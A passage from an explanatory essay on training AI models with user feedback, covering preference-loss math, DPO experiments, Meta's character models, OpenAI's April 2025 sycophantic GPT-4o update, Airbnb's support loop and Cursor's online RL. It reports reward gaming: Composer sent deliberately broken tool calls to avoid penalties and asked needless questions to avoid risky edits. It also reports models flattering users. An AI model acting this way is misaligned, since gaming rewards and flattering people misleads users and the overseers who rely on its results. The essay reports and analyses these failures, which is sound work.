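where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) turns any difference d into a number between 0 and 1. The formula treats that number as the probability that a person would choose the preferred answer.

If the reward model scores the short summary 1.2 and the long one 0.4, the difference is 0.8, σ(0.8) is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If it wrongly reverses the scores, the difference is −0.8, σ is 0.31 and the loss is 1.17. The training algorithm calculates how each weight affected the loss and changes the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss pushes the scores with a strength of 1 − σ, which is 0.69 when their order is wrong and 0.31 when it is right.

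The trained reward model then supplies the scores for reinforcement learning, which changes the assistant's weights. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. It keeps the same loss but replaces r with β log(p/p₀), where p is the probability the assistant gives to an answer, p₀ is the probability a frozen copy from before training gives to it, and β is a constant. Before training, p and p₀ are equal and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training makes the short summary 1.5 times as likely and the long one half as likely, their values of r differ by β log 3. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.64.

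The same formula shows which noise in users' reactions is harmless. Suppose the reactions to a certain kind of request favor the better answer with probability p. Over many pairs, the loss is lowest when the better answer's score exceeds the other's by log(p/(1 − p)), which is 2.2 for p = 0.9 and 0.85 for p = 0.7. Random mistakes therefore shrink the difference but leave the better answer ahead as long as p is above 0.5, and a firm can make up for them with more data. At p = 0.5 the reward model learns nothing about which answer is better. Below 0.5 it scores the worse answer higher, and more data from more users only reinforces the error.

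### What users' reactions added in Meta's experiment

Jin and colleagues tested two ways of learning from WildChat, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They kept the users' messages and had Llama write new answers to replace ChatGPT's. In one method, Llama rewrote an answer to address the user's complaint, and the researchers paired the rewrite with the original. In the other, which needs no complaint, Llama wrote 64 answers to a request. A reward model, which was given a short description of the user's tastes drawn from earlier conversations, picked the best and the worst. The researchers then trained Llama on the pairs with DPO.

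For each method they ran a control without the personal information. The control for rewriting generated a new answer without the complaint as input, and the control for scoring used a reward model that had no information about the user. To evaluate the results, they had OpenAI's o3 compare answers with ChatGPT's originals on conversations from 100 WildChat users, taking each user's past preferences into account. They also used AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two standard tests of how well a model follows instructions, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

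| Score (%) | Before training | Rewriting, no complaint seen | Rewriting with the complaint | Scoring, user unknown | Scoring, user known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WildChat users, overall | 32.5 | 46.3 | 52.0 | 47.9 | 51.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 20.9 | 34.7 | 35.2 | 77.0 | 77.9 |
| Arena-Hard | 21.3 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 64.4 | 64.3 |

The model improved a great deal under every method, but most of the improvement did not depend on users' reactions. Adding the complaint and the user's history raised scores by 3 to 6 points when the judge took account of the user's tastes, and by about a point or less on the general tests. The controls used real people's requests, which may be useful in themselves, but WildChat is public, so a firm with no users can train on it too.

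The gains from rewriting depended on a filter that dropped low-quality pairs and any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original. Without it, the gains fell from about 23 and 18 points to 2.5 and 3.3. Raw feedback was nearly useless here until an automatic judge filtered it, and that judge needs no access to the firm's own users. Diversity also helped, since training on conversations from 1,268 people worked better than training on the same amount of data from 10. This favours a firm with many users, although a thousand people is a small fraction of any big assistant's users.

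The most important result for technical work is that average accuracy on four mathematics and science reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 26.3% to 33.1%, though the training had used only mathematics. The researchers simulated the users because no public log has people working through hard problems with a model. They took 10,000 wrong solutions from PRM800K, a public collection in which people have marked each step of a solution as right or wrong, and wrote a follow-up message for each, such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". The model had to find the correction itself.

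This is decent evidence that pointing at a mistake is enough to teach a model something, and that what it learns in mathematics carries over to science. The experiment didn't include ordinary conversation, so it isn't evidence that learning from conversation transfers. Paid annotators pointed at the mistakes, and a restricted firm can hire annotators too. The researchers also compared the trained model only with the untrained one, so some of the gain may come from practice on 10,000 more problems rather than the feedback.

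### Gains on the tests that resemble the data

Chatbot Arena shares some of its conversations and votes with the firms whose models it ranks. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 open models together had received less than a third. To measure the effect of this data, they trained the same model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% or 70% Arena data. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, whose questions come from the Arena, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%, so the data are very useful to a firm that wants to top a ranking of chat answers. The model did not improve on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects.

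Liu and colleagues found an even narrower benefit. They had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, write better answers for 20,000 conversations in which users had given negative feedback. It did this once with the complaint included and once from scratch. As a further control, it answered 20,000 randomly chosen conversations. The researchers then trained two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate the answers.

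On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions written by people, models usually did better after training on answers that took users' complaints into account than after training on random conversations. With WildChat data, Vicuna scored 6.86 out of 10 with the complaints and 6.19 with random conversations. On WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex, models did worse with the complaints than with random conversations. Vicuna started at 26.0 on that test's scale, rose to 28.7 with random conversations, and fell to 23.4 with the complaints. Mistral rose to 56.2 with random conversations but only to 31.8 with the complaints. Most of these models' gains came from imitating a better model, whether or not a user had complained.

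One explanation Liu and colleagues offer is that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unspoken wishes. This helps with vague questions but does harm when a long request already states exactly what the person wants, as technical specifications often do. The study's design also puts the feedback at a disadvantage, because the users were complaining about older and weaker models whose faults GPT-4o-mini may not have shared. A firm with a live assistant receives complaints about its current model.

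### Whether automated judges miss the gains

Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that the feedback works and the judging is flawed. They took 500 hard requests, mostly in programming and mathematics, with answers from o3, and had a language model make four damaged versions of each answer, for instance by reversing a condition in code or swapping cause and effect. This gave 2,000 answers with known faults. A model then tried to improve each one, with or without a simulated user's comment on how to fix it.

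Gemini 3 Flash repaired 95.6% of the answers with the comment and 86.3% without it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B repaired 77.9% with it and 42.7% without. A bare statement that something was wrong also helped, by 3 percentage points for the larger model and 10 for the smaller. On 1,000 pieces of real feedback from public logs, the larger model's rate rose from 70% to 89% and the smaller's from 26% to 53%.

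Then they had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compare the two versions without seeing the feedback. For the larger model's repairs of the damaged answers, it preferred the version made without feedback more often (37.8% against 27.2%, with the rest ties). When only the version made with feedback had fixed the fault, the judge picked that version 54.6% of the time. With real feedback, the figure fell to 34%. The judge seemed to favour better style over a corrected error, and it tended to misjudge the same problems that a model of similar ability could not fix alone.

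Researchers who measure the value of user data with automated judges, as Jin and Liu did, may therefore underestimate it. It is less clear how much this possible bias changes Liu's conclusion. Don-Yehiya and colleagues improved answers one at a time without training a model, and they only expect the result to carry over to training. Their check on the real feedback is also weak, because human annotators agreed poorly with the automatic verdict on whether a fault had been fixed (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). The kappa was 0.81 on the damaged answers. A general bias against feedback also would not easily explain why the judge's scores in Liu's experiment rose on short questions and fell on long ones.

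If they are right, users supply feedback that a developer can't get by having one model grade another, because the grader misses the errors that matter. A firm limited to technical work would then need to get that feedback from someone other than the general public. The tests that showed this effect most clearly were in code and mathematics, where a program can run the code or check the proof, and a paying engineer's complaints can be as useful as those from a member of the public.

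### When users thank the assistant for a failure

In all of these experiments, the model trains once on a fixed log. In a live product, it would train repeatedly, on reactions to a model that earlier reactions had shaped. Kongsilp (2026, *Learning through Discernment*) simulated this with a very small model, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, working as a shopping assistant in an artificial online store. The model attempted 30 purchases a day for a simulated customer. Each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted as good, and most mornings it was tested on 50 purchases it never trained on.

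Without any learning, the model scored 14 out of 100 on day 14. When its work was judged by the true outcome, it scored 63. When the model judged its own work, its score rose quickly for a week and then fell back to 27. Using the customer's stated verdict, read without error, gave an average of 42, but the five runs varied widely. This method never accepted a failure, but customers gave clear approval so rarely that each run learned from at most seven purchases in two weeks, compared with about 250 when using the true outcome.

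Kongsilp then made the customers react more like people and had a separate small model interpret what they wrote. Three of five runs collapsed to a score of 3 or less after the first night because the interpreter had mistaken one to three polite farewells for success. In one such conversation, the assistant had bought nothing and the customer had written "thank you so much for trying to help me!" A better interpreter first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict, which cut the share of such farewells and polite complaints it misread from 16% to 1%. Four of five runs then stayed close to the true-outcome level for two weeks, but by day 60 their scores had fallen to between 9 and 22, apparently because there were so few clean lessons.

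Much of this wouldn't happen at a large firm that pools the reactions of millions of people. Three misread thank-yous wouldn't ruin its model, and it wouldn't run out of clear reactions in two weeks. The tiny model also learned only basic behavior, mainly to complete a purchase instead of browsing until it ran out of steps.

Kongsilp's last experiment shows a problem that more users would not solve. In a customer-service simulation, the customers saw only the conversation and not the database in which the assistant was supposed to change their booking or order. The interpreter read their reactions correctly, but in 80% of the attempts used for training, the assistant had failed and the customer had thanked it. Here p is well below one half, and more customers would have produced proportionally more wrong training examples. A student who asks a general assistant how a chemical reaction proceeds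 usually can't tell whether the answer is right either. A chemist who tries the reaction in the laboratory does find out, but that may be a week later, and she has little reason to go back to the chat and report it.

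## What training on chat users gained and damaged in live products

The customers who thanked Kongsilp's failing assistant were simulated, but Meta and OpenAI have each described what happened when they trained on conversations with real users and released the result to millions of people. Meta wanted its model to be more engaging and published its test results. OpenAI added users' ratings to the training of an April 2025 ChatGPT update and withdrew the update within days.

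### How Meta trained its social characters

People can create AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, give them a personality and instructions, chat with them and share them. In *CharacterFlywheel*, published in March 2026, Meta describes how it improved the model behind these characters over 15 versions. It developed the first seven between January and July 2024, testing them mainly on staff and contractors. It opened the product to the public on July 29, 2024, and released the other eight between August 2024 and spring 2025.

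Meta's goal was engagement, which it measured in two ways. Breadth is the average share of days on which a person in a test uses the product. Depth is the average amount of use, such as messages sent, among people who use it at all. Someone who sends 30 messages on two days of a seven-day test counts as 2/7 for breadth and 30 for depth.

Meta could not train on these numbers directly, because nobody can calculate how a change to one weight would affect whether people come back tomorrow. It used reward models as a substitute and repeated the same cycle for each version after the launch:

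1. Release a version and log people's conversations with it.
2. Filter out private and unsafe material, remove near-duplicates and balance what remains, so that no character makes up more than 3% of the sample.
3. Pay trained annotators to compare possible replies in these conversations and choose the more engaging one.
4. Train reward models on the annotators' choices, and use them to train the next version.
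5. Give that version to a random group of users, usually 10% of traffic, for seven days, and compare them with a group still using the old one.

Users' own reactions played only a minor part in this. Meta trained small models to predict whether a user would carry on chatting within ten minutes, send a heart or a thumbs up, or write a complaint. It found these signals noisy even after heavy filtering. It used two of them, carrying on and thumbs up, to help select training examples, while the main reward came from the annotators' choices. Users mostly contributed the conversations the model had to learn to continue. A restricted firm could hire annotators but would not have those conversations.

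### What the seven-day tests found

Each test compared a new version with the one before it. An asterisk marks a change whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

| Version | Released | Change in breadth (%) | Change in depth (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | August 2024 | −0.38 | +3.5 |
| 9 | September 2024 | +1.7* | +1.4 |
| 10 | September 2024 | +2.1* | +3.8* |
| 11 | October 2024 | +4.5* | +18.2* |
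| 12 | November 2024 | +0.05 | −2.9* |
| 13 | January 2025 | +2.1* | +19.4* |
| 14 | February 2025 | +8.8* | +11.2* |
| 15 | March 2025 | +0.41 | +5.0* |

Meta reports that seven of the eight versions improved both measures, but its detailed figures show that only six did. Version 8 fell on breadth and version 12 on depth. Of the six, only four improved clearly enough on both measures to rule out chance. This is still good evidence, because Meta assigned users to the groups at random. If all eight changes had lasted, they would have compounded to raise breadth by about a fifth and depth by about three quarters. A one-week test can't show whether they did last, since people may enjoy something because it is new. Meta also says that the models were not responsible for all the growth in use over the whole period.

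New features explain some of the gains. Version 9 let users ask for pictures, and Meta found that this alone raised breadth by 1.7%, that version's entire gain. Version 10 could also send pictures without being asked, which Meta considers the main reason for its improvement. A restricted firm could add a picture generator to its product without chat logs.

The strongest evidence that live users help comes from a separate test in which Meta trained the same starting model twice, once on conversations with the latest version and once on conversations with earlier versions. Training on the latest conversations gave 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. Meta's explanation is that a model learns most from the situations its current version gets into, and conversations with an older model contain that model's habits and mistakes. Liu and colleagues trained on complaints about other models, so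 they may have underestimated what a firm can learn from its own users.

Fresh data mattered for reward models too. Meta's reward model, trained on data up to mid-November 2024, predicted annotators' choices in the next batch of logged conversations 61.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. After it was trained on that batch as well, it was right 74.2% of the time on that batch, but its accuracy on older batches hardly improved. In Hagiu and Wright's model, what a firm learns from customers never loses value, whereas here it seems to go out of date within months. A leader's current traffic is therefore a bigger advantage than its stock of old conversations. A new rival with plenty of users could probably catch up fairly quickly, but this doesn't help a firm that may not have such users.

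Much of Meta's progress also came before the launch. In comparisons with GPT-4o, human judges chose Meta's replies 38.5% of the time for version 2 and 46.2% for version 7. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 7.5% between those versions, and to 5.8% in version 8. Meta got these gains from paid annotators and internal testers, so a firm without public users can still buy a good deal of skill at talking with people.

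Meta found in its live traffic that people who wrote in Hindi often got replies in English, and it built new training data from such cases. Between versions 13 and 15, the share of replies in the right language rose from 62% to 86% for Hindi and from 58% to 98% for Spanish. A firm could also have found this fault by hiring Hindi speakers, but only if it had thought to check.

### A reward score that rose while engagement fell

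Before releasing a version, Meta checks how often its reward models score the new replies above the old ones, with separate checks on internal and users' conversations. Version 12 won 70.7% of the comparisons on users' conversations, the highest figure Meta recorded, but only 43.7% on internal conversations. In the live test, breadth did not change and depth fell by 2.9%.

Meta attributes this to reward overfitting. A reward model is reliable only for replies similar to those it learned from. Reinforcement learning keeps changing the chat model to raise its score, and eventually the chat model produces unusual replies that the reward model overrates. Further training then raises the score without improving the replies.

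Meta's remedy was to keep the win rate below 65%, and ideally near 60%, but two of its most successful versions exceeded that limit. Version 11 won 66.5% of comparisons on users' conversations, and version 14 won 68.1%. A large disagreement between the two checks looks like a better warning, since they differed by 27 points for version 12 and by at most 11 for any other version released to the public. Any rule is a guess, though, because Meta had only one clear failure to learn from.

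After this failure Meta also decided against using its predictions of users' reactions as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. It had found four problems with them:

- Users tend to skip the thumbs up when the model asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so a model trained on ratings favours long answers over questions.
- People often rate at the end of a conversation, when both sides are exchanging thanks and compliments, so flattery becomes associated with a high score.
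- Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, have a different ratio of positive to negative reactions from others, so the predictor can do well by recognising the kind of conversation without judging the reply.
- The predictor gives too much weight to the user's mood earlier in the conversation.

The first of these would be especially harmful in technical work. The engineer with the cracking bracket needs a model that asks about the load, but a model trained on thumbs-up ratings would learn not to ask.

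More users would not reduce these problems, because they are not random noise. Random disagreement between annotators did little harm when Meta had three of them judge the same pairs of replies. A reward model trained on one randomly chosen judgement per pair predicted their unanimous choices 71.0% of the time, compared with 70.9% for one trained only on unanimous pairs.

Users' conversations can also teach a model bad habits that its reward does not encourage. Meta removed every emoji from the text its reward model scored, so that emojis could not raise the chat model's reward. The average number of emojis in the chat model's replies still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning, because it copied the style of the earlier messages in its training conversations.

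### OpenAI's flattering update

On Friday, April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It praised poor ideas and encouraged people's anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

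According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the ratings probably made the flattery worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

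An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen (OpenAI has not published its real figures). Suppose the main signal gives 1.0 to an answer that corrects the user and 0.6 to one that flatters them, while the ratings signal gives 0.3 to the correction and 0.9 to the flattery. If the ratings count for 20% of the total, the correction scores 0.86 and the flattery 0.66. If they count for 50%, the correction scores 0.65 and the flattery 0.75. The order reverses once the ratings count for more than 40%. The main signal scores the correction higher throughout, so a developer who looked at each signal separately would see nothing wrong.

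OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its standard behaviour tests looked good, but none measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because the small group of users who tried the new version liked it.

For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) of the New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about the episode. They report that users preferred the April version of ChatGPT and were more likely to return to it daily. When OpenAI looked for the cause, it found that it had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company described the same mistake as focusing too much on short-term feedback.

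According to *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article, ChatGPT also showed people two answers side by side millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distillation of their choices. In a passage that Low (2025) reposted, a person who worked on the model called the resulting rise in daily users a "wow" bump. If that is right, the data loop worked as it does in theory, but what it improved was how much people liked the answers.

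Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Nobody knows how many of these crises would have happened with a less flattering model, but they suggest how serious the harm may be when a firm trains a model to be liked.

Correcting the problem then hurt OpenAI commercially. Its next default model, GPT-5, validated people less, and some users complained that it was cold. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on February 13, 2026, some remaining users protested. By then only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used the model every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people.

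OpenAI's current measures of success might not catch the same sycophancy. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published that August, OpenAI rejected time spent as a goal and said it looks at whether people got what they came for and whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. The April version had done well on daily return. The separate test for sycophancy that OpenAI promised after the episode is more likely to help.

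### How strongly people prefer agreement

People's preference for answers that agree with them is weak, which matters when judging how far users are to blame for sycophantic models. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an automated grader to score how far each answer in three public collections of human choices agreed with the user. In the Chatbot Arena data, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other in 28.4% of comparisons, less agreeable in 19.8%, and equally agreeable in the rest. That gap of 8.6 percentage points compares with 10.6 in a collection Anthropic made with crowd workers and 1.5 in one that drew on annotators from five countries.

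Much of this preference for agreeable answers appeared where the user was right. But the Arena data also showed a difference of 23.4 points in favour of the agreeable answer when users made a moral or interpersonal claim that the grader judged invalid, compared with −2.3 in the five-country collection. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on who is choosing and what the firm asks them to judge. Of the three groups, Arena's voters are the most like ChatGPT's users, because they compare answers to their own questions.

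Even a weak preference can matter after training. Where the two Arena answers differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time. Under the preference loss, a reward model that learned from nothing else would score agreement log(0.59/0.41), or about 0.36, above disagreement. The chat model can earn this small bonus on almost every question, and agreeing is easier than being right. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also describes reinforcement learning increasing sycophancy as the chat model learns to exploit the reward model's higher scores for agreement.

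Having no public users would not fully protect a firm from this problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an automated judge instructed to emphasise values such as supportiveness and empathy. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one whose judge was instructed to play those values down. The researchers chose values likely to have this effect, so the result shows only that it can happen. Across 14 finished models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question, much as an assistant with memory does, had a larger effect of about 7 points.

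Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from five families, at stages from pre-training to release. The tendency to give up a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from the base models and present in every post-trained one. This is a serious fault in technical work, because a chemist who wrongly doubts a correct answer would get a wrong one in its place. A restricted firm that post-trains its models in the usual way should expect to have to correct it.

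### Feedback from support staff at Airbnb

Airbnb collected feedback from its human support agents, who knew more about the subject than its customers did. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that helps these agents answer customers. When a customer writes in, the system searches about ten thousand documents, selects some and suggests two replies. The agent chooses the better reply, records whether they used it and why, marks which documents were relevant and adds any missing information. Airbnb retrains the system on these records. In the trial, 40 agents labelled more than 5,000 cases during their normal work.

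Zhao and colleagues compared three systems: the original, one trained on labels that people had added to old cases in a separate exercise, and one trained on the agents' live labels.

| Score (%) | Original | Separate labelling | Live labelling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant documents found in the top 75 | 63.4 | 67.0 | 70.8 |
| Top 8 documents that were relevant | 35.7 | 39.4 | 41.0 |
| Helpfulness of the reply | 65.8 | 69.1 | 71.3 |
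| Overlap with the documents the agent cited | 9.7 | 11.2 | 13.4 |
| Correctness of the reply | 85.1 | 86.8 | 88.2 |

Separate labelling achieved between 40% and 70% of the gain from live labelling, depending on the measure. The comparison somewhat favours the live labels, because the test cases came from the same trial as those labels. The loop also cut the time needed to update the models from three months to weeks. Live labelling was most useful for identifying missing information. In a later test, the reviewers agreed with agents' records of missing information 76.5% of the time when the records were made during the conversation and 63.9% when they were made afterwards.

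The trial also repeated OpenAI's mistake in a milder form. When Airbnb trained only on which reply agents preferred, helpfulness rose from 69.4% to 76.6%, but the citation score fell from 12.3% to 10.9%. When it kept only the preferred replies that agents had also used, helpfulness rose less, to 71.8%, but the citation score rose to 13.7%. An agent who sends a reply to a customer takes responsibility for it, unlike one who only picks the nicer of two.

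A restricted firm could copy most of this with engineers at client companies, if the clients let it train on their data. The gains might be smaller with strong models. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the training on models of different sizes, helpfulness rose from 37% to 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model but only from 63% to 64% for a 70-billion-parameter model.

### Whether the models got better at technical work

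Meta tested its character models on standard technical exams, although it was not trying to raise their scores. The exams included MATH, which has competition math problems, and MBPP and HumanEval, which have short programming tasks.

| Score (%) | Llama 70B baseline | Version 7, July 2024 | Version 8, August 2024 | Version 14, February 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 68.0 | 50.5 | 55.4 | 58.7 |
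| MBPP | 86.0 | 66.6 | 70.0 | 55.8 |
| HumanEval | 80.5 | 77.4 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 46.7 | 39.3 | 42.0 | 44.2 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 83.6 | 79.5 | 83.2 | 84.5 |

Version 7 was worse than the baseline on all five exams, and much worse on MATH and MBPP. Meta had finished it before the public launch, so conversations with the public did not cause the drop. Tuning the model to be engaging may explain only part of it. *CharacterFlywheel* describes version 7 as tuned from Llama 3.1 in one place and from Llama 3 in another, and dates it to July 22, 2024, a day before Meta released Llama 3.1. The original Llama 3 was much weaker at mathematics than Llama 3.1. If version 7 was built on it, much of the apparent damage is the difference between the two starting models.

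The change from version 8 to version 14 is better evidence of the effect of users' data, because Meta was training on public conversations throughout those months. Scores rose by 3.3 points on MATH, 2.2 on GPQA and 1.3 on MMLU, stayed the same on HumanEval, and fell by 14.2 on MBPP. Meta also mixed in Llama's general training data to protect the benchmark scores, so even the small gains may not have come from users' data. Over the same period, the model became far better at keeping people chatting.

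The evidence from OpenAI points the same way. Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that pre-release versions of GPT-4o that were trained heavily on user signals showed little improvement on the company's internal tests of science and reasoning. The account is secondhand and gives no scores. But it concerns a leading general assistant with hundreds of millions of users, and the people who worked on the model had no obvious reason to play down its abilities.

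The version OpenAI restored in April 2025 seems to contradict this. It dated from March and was itself too flattering, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company kept it because it had improved at mathematics, science and coding. But OpenAI makes many changes in each update, and its engineers were working on science and coding separately, so the improvements could easily have come from that work.

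Meta asked its annotators which reply was more engaging, and a thumbs up from a ChatGPT user shows that they liked an answer, whether or not it was right. Neither group was judging technical work as such. Airbnb's agents could usually tell whether a reply was right, and its system's correctness improved by about 3 points, half of which the company could have gained without a live loop. But the system mostly learned Airbnb's own policies and where to find them.

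## Learning from programmers who use coding assistants

Programmers can judge an assistant's work better than most of the people whose conversations Meta and OpenAI trained on. Their editor can also record whether they keep the code or rewrite it. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, trains on these reactions several times a day. It has described this loop in some detail, but nearly all the figures are its own.

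### When a suggestion is worth showing

Cursor Tab is a model that predicts a programmer's next edit. Whenever she types a character or moves her cursor, it can show a suggestion, which she accepts by pressing Tab. Jain (2025) reports in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles over 400 million requests a day, which gives Cursor a large record of accepted and rejected suggestions.

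A wrong suggestion distracts the programmer, and sometimes even a perfect model couldn't know what she will do next. Tab therefore has to learn when to show nothing. In a simplified version of Cursor's method, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

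The expected reward is positive only when p, the probability of acceptance, is above 25%, so a model that maximises its reward will show a suggestion only above that threshold. With a reward of A for acceptance and −B for rejection, the threshold is B/(A + B). Rewards of 0.6 and −0.4 would raise it to 40%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether Tab can jump to another place in the code.

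Cursor trains Tab by a policy gradient method, which rests on the formula

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a|s,θ) · R(s,a)].

θ is the model's weights, J is its average reward, s is the state of the code, a is the model's action and R is the reward. π(a|s,θ) is the probability that the model takes action a in state s. For each logged suggestion, the training algorithm finds the change to the weights that would make that suggestion more likely, multiplies that change by the reward, and averages over many suggestions. The reward for an acceptance is three times as large as the reward for a rejection and has the opposite sign. At p = 25%, rejections are three times as common as acceptances, so their effects on the weights cancel.

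The average has to be taken over suggestions from the current weights. After an update, the old logs come from a model that Cursor no longer runs, so Cursor releases the new version to users and collects their reactions. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Meta similarly found that conversations with the latest version of its characters were more useful than older ones. A rival that bought Cursor's old logs could still learn from them, but it couldn't use this method without programmers using its own model.

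The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its accept rate is 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions barely changes. Suppose the old model made 100 suggestions and programmers accepted 30 (an invented figure, since Cursor doesn't publish the real one). The new model would make 79, and programmers would accept 38.4% of them, or about 30. Rejected suggestions would fall from 70 to 49.

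Tab seems mostly to have learned when not to make a suggestion. This helps programmers by interrupting them less, but it is little evidence that the model got better at writing code. Accepted suggestions may have become longer or more useful, but Cursor gives no figures for that or for how often the accepted code was correct.

It also doesn't compare its method with a cheaper one. In 2022 a programmer who reverse-engineered GitHub Copilot, a rival product, found a small separate model that scored each suggestion using 11 facts, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Jain and his co-authors guess that the score estimated the chance of acceptance.

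### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer, Cursor's model for larger jobs, is an agent that reads files, edits them and runs commands until it has finished a task. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains it on live use. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from people's sessions with the current version, turns their reactions into rewards and updates the weights. It then runs automatic tests to check that the new version isn't worse before releasing it. The cycle takes about five hours.

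Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by giving different versions to different users. Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the model responded 10.3% faster. Cursor doesn't give the starting rates, the number of users, the length of the test or the margin of error. Some users may also have complained less because they waited less. Code that stays can still be wrong. Cursor currently gets its feedback within about an hour of an edit, but a programmer may not find a security hole for months.

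The gains are small, so they are hard to detect without many users. Jackson and colleagues write that the signal is noisy and that training needs large batches of data to make progress. A rough calculation suggests that a smaller firm could still measure the gains. If 20% of follow-ups had been dissatisfied before (again an invented figure), a 3.13% cut would bring this down to about 19.4%. A firm would need about 65,000 messages for each of the two versions to detect that change reliably. A thousand engineers who each sent 50 messages a day would produce enough in about three days, or somewhat longer because one person's messages resemble each other. Training on the signal takes far more data than measuring it, so each training cycle would take longer at a firm with fewer users.

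### How Composer avoided bad marks

Tab learns to hold back because showing nothing earns it a reward of zero. Cursor unintentionally gave Composer a similar way to get zero. Composer reads files and runs commands by sending requests in a fixed format, called tool calls. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to send a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail at the task, to avoid a negative reward.

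The arithmetic is the same as for Tab. Suppose success gets a reward of 1 and failure gets −1. An agent with a 30% chance of success has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 if it tries, and 0 if it breaks the call. Breaking the call therefore gives a higher expected reward whenever the chance of success is below one half. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

The other fault was harder to spot. Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits, and it learned to put off risky ones by asking the user clarifying questions, since it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor does want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant that Composer kept benefiting however often it asked. Without a fix, the share of sessions with edits would have dropped sharply. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward. The original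 reward didn't measure whether a question was needed. Thumbs-up ratings don't either, and Meta had found that they have the opposite fault of discouraging a model from asking questions.

Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating is easier to catch with live users. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but people trying to get work done will object. That is probably true of faults that annoy people quickly. But Cursor says it caught the excess of questions through its own monitoring. Both faults came from how Cursor turned users' reactions into rewards, so with more users Composer would have learned the same tricks faster.

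### What simulated training and the base model contributed

Composer 2, which Cursor released in March 2026, was a much larger step than the changes in the live test. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI. Cursor continued the model's pre-training on data that was mostly code, then ran reinforcement learning on many simulated coding tasks.

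In these simulations, the agent gets a codebase on a virtual machine and the same tools as in the real product. It attempts each task several times, and Cursor updates the weights based on how good the solutions are. Cursor also adds rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for habits such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished.

Cursor ran all the models below with its own software. CursorBench is its private test, and the other two are public.

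| Score (%) | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 1 | Composer 1.5 | Composer 2 | GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 38.0 | 44.2 | 61.3 | 63.9 |
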